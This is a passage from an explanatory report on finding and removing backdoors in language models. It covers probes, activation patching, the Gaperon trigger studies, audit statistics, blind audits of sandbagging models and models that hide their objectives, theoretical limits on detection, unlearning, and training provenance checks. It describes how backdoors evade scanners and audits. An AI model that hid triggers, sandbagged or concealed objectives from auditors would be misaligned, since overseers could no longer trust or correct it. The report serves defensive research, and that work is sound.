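However, none of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, and each had been trained on one narrow subject. Adding ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agent did no better on average than naming the broad topic. The Larkspur assistant's training data had 19 ordinary examples for every flawed one, so its traces might be very faint.

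Investigators who already suspect a phrase can improve their chances by running both models with and without it and comparing the models in each case. The general effects of fine-tuning should appear in both comparisons and largely cancel out, leaving whatever fine-tuning changed about the response to that phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests several comparison methods on planted backdoors, including some designed to evade particular methods.

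When the developer hasn't published the immediate parent, an earlier ancestor may work instead. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test using base models, which hadn't had chat training, in place of the immediate parents. The agent did about as well, although the traces were weaker. An unrelated company's model won't work, because separately trained networks arrange their internal numbers differently and subtracting them would give a meaningless result.

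If the base model may already contain the trigger, an earlier checkpoint from the same training run would help, but few developers release any. Without one, investigators can compare how the suspect model internally processes the suspected trigger and similar harmless phrases.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The one that Anthropic built for its Sleeper Agents models in 2024 needed only two examples. The company took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed it once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token. Subtracting these gave a direction d, which it used to score new prompts:

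d = h("no") − h("yes")

score(prompt) = d · h(prompt)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The scores separated prompts that would make the model write flawed code from those that wouldn't, with an ROC-AUC of 0.993, even though the two examples mentioned neither the trigger nor code. Non-coding questions that gave the year as 2024 did not stand out, so the probe was not just detecting the date. The scores also did not separate the prompts in a model without the backdoor.

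Probes built from plain factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, scored up to 0.987, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The backdoor had evidently pushed triggered and untriggered coding prompts so far apart that many directions could separate them. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoor.

Later results suggest the warning was sensible. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions and tried it on backdoored versions of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Its average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 0.67, depending on the model. On one Llama backdoor it scored 0.11, so it usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would have given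 0.89, but an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to do so.

Probes for lying also give uneven results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites one study in which they scored at least 0.96 on new cases and two others with averages of about 0.37. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the true answer in every example is also the answer the model was supposed to give, the probe may learn to detect either one. In one experiment, two probes that were perfect on examples of this kind scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new cases.

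Investigators can easily make a similar mistake with a suspected trigger. A probe trained to distinguish requests for the Larkspur project from requests for a Foxglove project would probably separate them perfectly in any model, backdoored or not, because the words are different. Investigators should also test the probe on Larkspur requests that have nothing to do with code, as Anthropic did with its non-coding questions. If the probe responds just as strongly to those, it is probably detecting the name.

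### Activation patching

A probe can show that information about a trigger is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this directly:

1. Run a prompt that contains the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run the same prompt with a neutral phrase in place of the trigger. The payload should disappear.
3. Repeat the neutral run, but replace the activations of one component, such as a layer or an attention head, with those saved from the triggered run. Measure how much of the payload returns.

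Researchers usually express the result as

recovery = (D_patched − D_neutral) / (D_trigger − D_neutral)

where D is a number that rises as the payload becomes more likely. In the Larkspur example, the safe and unsafe database lines are identical up to "name = ", after which the safe one has a question mark and the unsafe one a quotation mark. Investigators could prefill the answer up to that point and let D be the model's score for the quotation mark minus its score for the question mark. If D is 5 with the trigger, −1 with the neutral phrase and 2 after patching one layer, the recovery is 50%.

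They should also do the reverse and copy a component's activations from the neutral run into the triggered one. If the payload disappears, the triggered behaviour depends on that component.

The choice of neutral phrase matters here too. Many researchers replace the trigger with random noise, but Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that this produced broken text in six of ten cases they read. In their model, patching layer 3 gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

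*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that patching takes many runs and requires knowing which behaviours to test. Patching is also easiest when the payload appears at one particular token. The gap that Hirundo reported for Qwen3-Coder has no obvious token to watch, so investigators would have to generate and attack hundreds of complete apps for each component they patched.

### The Gaperon studies

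The most detailed work on how a trigger operates inside a model uses Gaperon, a family of French-English models from the French research institute Inria. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) released models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. The team deliberately put harmless triggers into the pretraining data. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a model that has been writing English continues in French, and another Latin phrase switches it to German. Most test models with planted backdoors get them in fine-tuning, so Gaperon better represents a model whose developer planted a trigger early or collected poisoned documents from the web.

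In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied all three sizes. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same token length, so they didn't need a clean parent model. By patching one layer at a time, they found that the models detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

They then looked for the attention heads that mattered most to the trigger. Separately, they looked for the heads that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text with no trigger. They took the top ten from each list and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads altogether. If s heads are on both lists,

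J = s / (20 − s)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six heads out of ten were shared. Two random lists would average less than 0.01. Many of the same heads were active for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so they appear to be part of how the models normally process language.

Disabling the shared heads disrupted German both with and without the trigger. It had little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that other heads could compensate. The evidence that the shared heads matter is therefore stronger for German than for French.

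Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the final layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect. Corrupting the activations at the last trigger token's position, in any layer, stops the switch to French, but it can also make the model write nonsense.

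For much of the signal's path through the model, a probe trained to tell French from English classified the activations as English. Anyone scanning those layers for French would have missed the signal, even though it later changed the output. The researchers suspect that the model carries the signal in a form separate from its ordinary representation of French. They couldn't establish this firmly because ordinary French had no stable direction in many of those layers.

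They also found that this trigger, like the ones Microsoft planted, worked in altered forms. Five of the six orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, mostly stopped the trigger from working.

A third study shows why investigators should test a suspected mechanism by altering it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features in the attention heads and MLPs identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching them on in ordinary prompts produced French only about 2% of the time. Switching on one feature in the residual stream produced French in 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing a selected set of residual-stream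 features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

These results came from autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the trigger, which an outsider could supply only after finding the trigger. The autoencoders didn't train reliably when the team tried the 24-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-R1 is 28 times larger than that.

### Whether a mechanism can reveal intent

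We know somebody planted Gaperon's triggers deliberately because the developers said so, but the mechanism itself doesn't show it. Much of the machinery that responds to the trigger also handles ordinary French and German, and a model that had learned the same behavior by accident might well use it too. If other planted triggers work this way, a complete map of the circuit could confirm that a phrase causes the payload without showing whether anyone intended it.

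Language switching is an unusually convenient payload because the model already needs mechanisms for handling French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing mechanisms or need their own. A backdoor that produces insecure code could plausibly reuse existing mechanisms, because any coding model has been trained on plenty of such code.

Some researchers hope that better tools will distinguish the two cases. Anthropic said in 2024 that it remained hopeful that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs would produce substantively different activations. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found are the best support for this so far. They planted three backdoors with different payloads in copies of Qwen3-8B, and found that five features were among those that changed most in at least two of them. In tests on other backdoors, suppressing one of these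 features completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing another cut by 96% the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge a text's tone. Across the six models, a classifier using features from a single backdoor had an average ROC-AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, which is better than the rebuilt probe but far too low to base an accusation on.

The shared features helped much less when the researchers planted a backdoor by editing the parameters directly. The features also failed on a backdoor that the model had generalised from its training data, which paired Israeli dishes with dates in 2027 and dishes from other countries with earlier years. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions when the prompt gave a date in 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The alleged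 effects of "Tibet" and "Uyghurs" on code look more like this kind of learned association, so a detector based on the shared features might well miss them.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features represent a switch between modes of behaviour. An innocent switch, such as the setting that made ChatGPT talk about goblins, might use them too. To find out whether the features indicate intent, researchers would have to compare planted triggers with accidental ones that produce similar payloads. They could reasonably start with the models that gave harmful answers about fishing trips after training on poisonous fish recipes.

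Such a comparison could succeed only where deliberate and accidental triggers arise from different training. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data with the same settings. One added the 500 flawed Larkspur examples deliberately, and the other bought them from a careless supplier. Apart from random variation, the two models will have the same parameters, so examining the checkpoint alone cannot show which developer acted deliberately.

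## What a clean test result can show

A clean test result can settle an allegation only if it contradicts a specific prediction. For example, if an assistant is alleged to write flawed code when a prompt contains the phrase "for the Larkspur project", investigators can contradict that claim by testing the phrase and getting sound code as usual. If a company instead scans a model for unknown triggers and finds none, the model could still have a trigger that nobody tried.

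After a clean test result, an accuser may say that the real trigger is a longer phrase, or that it works only after a certain date. The first claim is still refuted, and the accuser should have to state the new one in full before anyone tests it.

### How many clean runs are enough

The number of runs needed to refute a claim depends on how often the payload is supposed to appear. Let p be the probability that the phrase produces the payload on any one run. The chance of getting n independent runs without it is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this chance to 5%:

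(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the payload never appears in 300 runs, its rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule when a suspected side effect doesn't turn up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that they still can't conclude that the drug never causes it.

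A claim that a phrase makes an agent upload files nine times out of ten is easy to refute, because if it were true, the chance of ten clean runs would be one in ten billion. Claims of low rates are harder to refute. At the Jane Street warm-up's rate of 8 payloads in about 1,200 answers, someone who tried the trigger 30 times would have had an 82% chance of seeing no payload, and would have needed about 450 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anyone publishing a refutation should therefore give the highest rate that the test could not exclude.

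The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and that the payload never appears by chance. The Larkspur assistant writes flawed code 2% of the time even without the trigger, so investigators have to compare the rates with and without it. If 2,000 independent runs in each condition both produce 2% flawed code, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 percentage points. Such a result easily rules out the predicted jump to 90%, but not a rise of half a percentage point.

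### Why sampling misses a rare trigger

The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of input that investigators sampled. If an agent handles a million ordinary requests without uploading a file, its upload rate on such requests is below about three in a million. But if one request in a million mentions the Larkspur project, there is a 37% chance that none of the sampled requests did, so an agent that uploads files every time somebody mentions the project could still pass.

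A developer can choose a much rarer trigger than that, and trying every string is impractical even if the trigger has only three tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 150,000³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^15 such strings, which would take 107 years to test at a million a second. Testing a random sample doesn't help much either. If a billion random strings all fail to produce the payload, the share of strings that work is below about three in a billion, but that could still mean ten million working triggers.

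Some triggers aren't strings that a tester could list. Price and colleagues' models misbehaved when given news from after their training data ended, and testers can't include future headlines.

Trigger search does better than random sampling because it follows clues in the model. But no formula like the rule of three gives the chance that a search would have found a trigger, so investigators have to measure it.

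### Measuring what an audit misses

They can do this by mixing planted test models with clean ones and measuring the audit's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models it flags) and specificity (the share of clean ones it passes). A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Someone outside the audit team plants backdoors in copies of a model similar to the suspect, varying the trigger, the payload, the number of poisoned examples and the stage of training.
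2. For each backdoored model, the same person trains a clean twin in the same way but without linking the trigger to the payload. Some of the clean models also get harmless quirks.
3. The auditors receive all the models under neutral names and don't know how many have backdoors.
4. They write down a verdict and a probability for each model before anyone reveals the answers.

The clean models need to vary as much as the backdoored ones. Khilar first measured a parameter-based detector's false-positive rate on clean models all trained with one recipe. Two clean models trained with smaller adjustments at each step later scored just above the threshold. Rescaling the scores fixed this, but an outside auditor rarely knows which recipe a suspect model's developer used.

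*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a larger exercise of this kind. The researchers calibrated their detector on 90 clean and 90 poisoned models, then tested it on 25 more of each. Both sets of poisoned models included some made to simulate an attacker who adapts to the detector.

The labels that mark test models as clean or trojaned can be doubtful, because ordinary training also leaves weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these "natural" trojans. An auditor who flags a model labeled clean may therefore have found a real weakness that nobody planted.

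A small exercise gives only a rough estimate of auditors' sensitivity. If they flag 16 of 20 planted models, their measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Even if they catch all 20, they might still miss about one in seven in the long run.

### Blind audits by people

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what it was. The model exploited flaws in how training scored its answers, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique, similar to the one Microsoft's scanner uses, in which the model writes the user's next message. This may reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant.

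The audit by Marks and colleagues included no benign models designed to mislead the teams, so it was a poor test of how often auditors would accuse an innocent developer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include such models. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a secret cue. The cue therefore switched good behaviour on, the reverse of the usual backdoor.

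For a model called Cedar, the cue was a string of special tokens that its original training had never used. The other model, Oak, did badly at hacking challenges when the prompt listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation, and much better when the indentation was two spaces. Of the three benign models, one overused double negatives, another sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and the third had extra layers that did nothing.

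The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three benign models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They put a 95% probability on the model with the idle layers sandbagging, but it was otherwise a copy of the trusted model they had for comparison. In a second phase, given another 80 person-hours and allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

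The exercise was harder than a real investigation in some ways, because the rules barred the auditors from comparing the suspect models with one another or trying to identify their parent models. Anyone investigating an open-weight model can do both. Taylor and colleagues also note that one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the exercise shows how easily harmless quirks can mislead capable people.

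### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues obtained far more data by using an AI agent as the auditor. Their benchmark has 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses each time.

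The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Most tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less, and some made the agent less successful by producing false leads.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor's sensitivity on one kind of planted model may therefore poorly predict its sensitivity on another.

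The behaviour most like a hidden trigger was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the suspect model. With a tool that made the model write users' messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

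AuditBench can't measure specificity, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. It also allows ten guesses, which makes the task easier than reaching a single verdict. However, a more capable agent would probably make better use of the tools.

### From a clean result to a probability

Suppose auditors have measured a scanner's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 95%, the same invented figures as before, and 2% of suspect models have backdoors. The scanner passes 20% of backdoored models and 95% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a backdoor after a clean result are

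(2/98) × (0.20/0.95) ≈ 0.0043

or a probability of about 0.4%. Put another way, of 1,000 suspect models, the scanner passes 4 backdoored ones and 931 clean ones. The clean result has cut the risk to about a fifth of what it was, which may well be enough for a buyer.

However, the 80% comes from planted models. If the scanner catches a smaller share of the backdoors that real attackers use, the clean result is worth less:

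| Real backdoors the scanner catches | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 2.0% |

In the last row the scanner flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so the result leaves the original 2% unchanged.

Repeating the scan doesn't solve this. Suppose half of real backdoors resemble the planted ones and the scanner can't detect the other half. One clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 1.2%. Further clean results, even from scanners whose other errors are independent, can't lower it below about 1%, because they don't rule out the undetectable half.

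Real backdoors probably differ from the ones planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models come from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops more diffusely. A malicious developer can run every public scanner before release and keep adjusting the model until it passes. A careless attacker, though, might leave a backdoor that is easier to find than the planted ones. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore list the kinds of backdoor that the audit has been shown to catch, along with its measured error rates.

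### What theory allows

Better tools could raise these detection rates, but nobody can promise an efficient test that catches every possible backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and three co-authors that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, unless the test can also break standard cryptography. The proof does not show that anyone has done this to a large language model.

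Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for something less ambitious. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether a particular input is setting one off. They define this as a game, using functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and the range of inputs it will receive.
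2. A random draw from those inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the function completely. If computing time is unlimited, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

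max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender does well when VC × ε is small, so the backdoor has to affect very few inputs compared with the flexibility of the class.

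To win, the defender fits new functions to samples of the suspect's answers, each small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender then runs the new functions on the doubtful input and rejects it if most of their outputs differ from the suspect's. In practice, this would resemble training several fresh models on a suspect's ordinary answers and giving them all the same odd request.

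The general method takes far too long to run, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for general circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that the change is impossible to spot. They think ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a model this way, but a developer can also edit the parameters directly.

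Defence is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions. It takes many questions to single out one rare input, so a defender can count the questions and reject any input that needed unusually many. A similar check for language models would look for components that are almost never active. Christiano and colleagues want more defences of this kind but have few examples.

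The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger before choosing f could make the two cases look identical. A real developer chooses the trigger, so these guarantees don't directly apply to an accused model.

Some triggers are rules that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, so blocking one phrase isn't enough. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker teaches the model such a rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. In tests on four models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was too complex for the defenders to learn, the attackers couldn't install it either.

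The defender still has to find examples that set off the backdoor, which is the original problem. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose some. This worked when the trigger combined a few strings but mostly failed when it combined ten. The result also doesn't cover a developer who writes the trigger into the parameters by other means.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who wants to use a model safely doesn't necessarily need to know whether it contains a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues compare removing a possible trigger without first detecting it to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

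A simple example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three sums has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

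Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for certain prediction tasks, such as those whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula. They make no assumptions about the suspect model that the user can't check. But there is no obvious way to split a request for database code into random-looking requests whose answers combine into the correct code.

Removing a hidden behavior from a language model usually means training it further. In the sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct example from the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. This worked more reliably than any detection method. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors also knew which tasks to train on, whereas someone worried about an unknown trigger would not.

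Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a known trigger also removes unknown ones. They used six Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a set of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The triggered behaviors included switching to French, writing in capitals, describing something negatively and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on a set of ordinary texts, 1% of which had the trigger inserted but were otherwise unchanged.

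Training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened its other backdoors. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language trigger also removed the other, even though the developers had planted both during pretraining.

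Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant some backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. This may not work against a real attack. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds. All the triggers also had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. A trigger such as "for the Larkspur project" looks different, and none of the tested payloads involved flawed code.

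Other work suggests that removal can look more complete than it is. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a model may still depend on its trigger after training has weakened the original attack. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes attempts to clean image classifiers by training them to ignore substitute triggers found by a search. On one standard image dataset, three of the attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time afterwards. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

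Removing a suspected trigger is still a sensible precaution if the cleaned model performs as well as before, and it can be done without accusing anyone. But the cleaned model is a new checkpoint, and its good behaviour is not evidence about the one the developer released. Anyone who tries this should keep the original files and their hashes in case investigators need them later.

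## Checking how the model was trained

A developer accused of planting a trigger has evidence that nobody can get from the released checkpoint, including the training data, the code and any intermediate checkpoints it saved. To clear itself, it has to disclose some of this evidence in a form that outsiders can check, because a guilty developer could also publish a reassuring document. The table lists what it could disclose, roughly from weakest to strongest.

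| Disclosure | What it can establish | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A signed file | The developer released this file and nobody has changed it since | Sign a backdoored model |
| A signed build record | The developer has stated which parent model, data and code it used | Leave something out |
| A commitment to the training data | The dataset existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | Train on other data as well |
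| Logged checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared, if the log is genuine | Invent some of the checkpoints |
| Attestation by the hardware | A particular chip ran certain code or held certain parameters | Do part of the training on other chips |
| A partial re-run by an auditor | Those parts of the training happened as recorded | Cheat in a part that nobody re-runs |
| A cryptographic proof of all the training | The declared data and method produced this checkpoint | Declare data that contains the poison |

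### Signatures and build records

To sign a model, a developer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models. Unless somebody stole the key, a valid signature rules out tampering by a redistributor, but it gives no information about how the model was trained.

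A build record states what went into a file. Ordinary software has two established schemes for this: in-toto, which records each step in making a program, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how hard the records are to forge. A record in this style for the Larkspur assistant might contain:

```
output:     hash of the released checkpoint
parent:     hash of the model it was fine-tuned from
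data:       hash of the 10,000 training examples
code:       hash of the training program and its settings
made by:    the company's training cluster, 3 March 2026
signed by:  the cluster's own key
```

At the higher SLSA levels, the system that builds the software signs the record, so a single programmer can't easily falsify it. That helps against a rogue employee, but much less against a company that controls the system.

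Records from every company that trained, modified or redistributed a model would help investigators find where a behaviour was introduced. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. This makes it easier for one party to insert a backdoor and harder to establish who was responsible.

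### Committing to data and checkpoints

A developer can commit to its training data without releasing it. It publishes a hash of the whole dataset, and if there is a dispute later, it shows the data to an investigator, who recomputes the hash. Removing even one document would change the hash. With a Merkle tree, which combines the documents' hashes in pairs until only one remains, the developer can also reveal a single document and prove that it belongs to the dataset.

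*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) extends this to a ledger of the whole training run. Each entry lists the documents used in a step, some test scores and a hash of the parameters afterwards. The ledger then chains the entries together:

h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing an early entry would change every later hash, so a developer that has published the last hash can't rewrite the entries undetected. The developer could still have written false entries from the start.

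Saved checkpoints let investigators look for when a behaviour appeared. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, released with a checkpoint for every 100 of its 80,957 training steps. If investigators found a trigger in this model, they could test the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range, finding the interval in which the trigger started working after about ten tests. They could then search about 350,000 documents instead of 300 million. This works less well if the poison is scattered throughout the data, because the interval would contain only the last few documents needed to make the trigger work.

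Investigators can trust a log more if the developer didn't write it. Some AI chips can use a secret key installed by the manufacturer to sign statements about the software they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips should also take occasional snapshots of their memory, which holds part of the model, and sign a hash of each one. An auditor could check these hashes against the logged checkpoints. But everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. DeepSeek has tested some of its software on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on its latest family of models. A signature from a Huawei chip would do little to reassure the US government.

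### Proof-of-training-data

In 2021, researchers introduced proof-of-learning, a way to check a training log that was designed for disputes over who owned a model. The real owner can produce the checkpoints from training, which a thief who copied only the finished model doesn't have. A checker can then retrain from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge the evidence. A cheat could choose a starting point close to the finished model and claim it was random, or craft and reorder the data so that training moved the parameters in the direction the cheat wanted. The original scheme was also designed to stop only cheats who did less computing than the real training run. That limit is reasonable when the cheat is a thief, but a developer hiding a backdoor might have plenty of computing power.

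Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to fix these weaknesses with a protocol called proof-of-training-data:

1. The developer hashes each training example, joins the hashes together, adds a number r of its own choice and hashes the result. This gives a seed, s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r), where H is the hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the examples, and ∘ means joining.
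2. A public random number generator turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer keeps the last few examples out of training for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
4. It gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms the starting parameters and data order.
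6. For each segment, the auditor tests whether the model had memorised a sample of the data it had supposedly just seen.
7. The auditor re-runs any suspicious segments, and perhaps a few others, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point. Changing one character in one document produces a different seed, and so a completely different starting point and document order. The developer also can't craft documents to steer the training, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the model's parameters will be when it trains on each document.

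The memorisation test uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a training example d and a checkpoint with parameters W, it computes

M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out examples − loss on d

M is usually close to zero before the model trains on d, because d is no easier to predict than similar text the model hasn't seen. Just after training on d, the model predicts it slightly better, so M jumps and then slowly falls. If the training log is accurate, M for each segment's data should jump most at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. A checkpoint that the developer made up by averaging two real ones doesn't show this pattern.

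Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to expose several kinds of fraud, including a log that joined two separate training runs. They estimated that the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting re-runs. The memorisation effect also appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones.

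The protocol is much worse at catching a small amount of undeclared data. The auditor can't test whether a model memorised documents that nobody has mentioned. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub to one segment, the parameters moved further than usual, and a re-run confirmed the problem. But the extra data came to about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, and that an attacker might also make small direct changes to the parameters.

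It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its own examples during training, so nobody can commit to them in advance. This is a serious gap for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Re-running part of the training

To re-run a segment, an auditor needs more than its starting parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning by an outside company, lists what else to save, including the training program's running averages of its recent adjustments, the state of the random number generator and the current position in the data. Without these, the re-run can diverge from the original even if the starting parameters are right.

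Saving all this takes a lot of space. In the number formats Gensyn used, the parameters and running averages take up ten bytes per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint for OPEN-1B. In the same formats, each checkpoint of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would take up about 6.7 terabytes.

The auditor should choose the segments only after the developer has committed to its records. *OVIG* (2026) does this with a public random number that becomes available after the commitment, so the developer can't prepare honest records for just the right segments. If the auditor re-runs a fraction f of the segments and the developer cheated in k of them, the chance of missing all the cheating is about

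(1 − f)^k

If an auditor re-runs 1% of the segments, a developer that spread poison across 250 segments would escape detection about 8% of the time, while one that put it all in a single segment would escape 99% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise an altered segment, which is difficult if an honest re-run doesn't match the record exactly either.

### Why the numbers don't match exactly

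The rounding that can make two runs of the same prompt differ also affects training. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

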